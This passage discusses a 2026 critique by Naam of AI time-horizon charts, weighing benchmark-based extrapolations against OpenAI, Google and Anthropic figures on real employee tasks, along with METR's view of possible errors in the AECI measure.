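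Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, questioned both the level and the growth of AI time horizons. He compared extrapolated time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own employees had given to AI. For September 2026, he estimated from test scores an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies real time horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

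Naam's ratios depend heavily on the 80% standard. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the report that Naam used, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The time horizon for real work at a success rate close to one half was therefore hours, not minutes. Naam also considered the objection that some tasks may have been impossible. If 15% were, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

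The OpenAI figures also show fast progress in real work, since the success rate on those two-to-four-hour tasks had been 23% in March. They don't go back far enough to show whether progress sped up, and they come from a different company from the one whose acceleration is in dispute.

METR lists possible errors in both directions (translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). The AECI may exaggerate Anthropic's acceleration because it concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. But METR also saw evidence that the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work. Naam criticised Anthropic for publishing less about this work than OpenAI had. Monthly success rates on a fixed mix of Anthropic employees' tasks, starting well before October 2025, would show whether the change at Mythos was a step, a steeper slope or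 both, and whether it extended beyond the tests.
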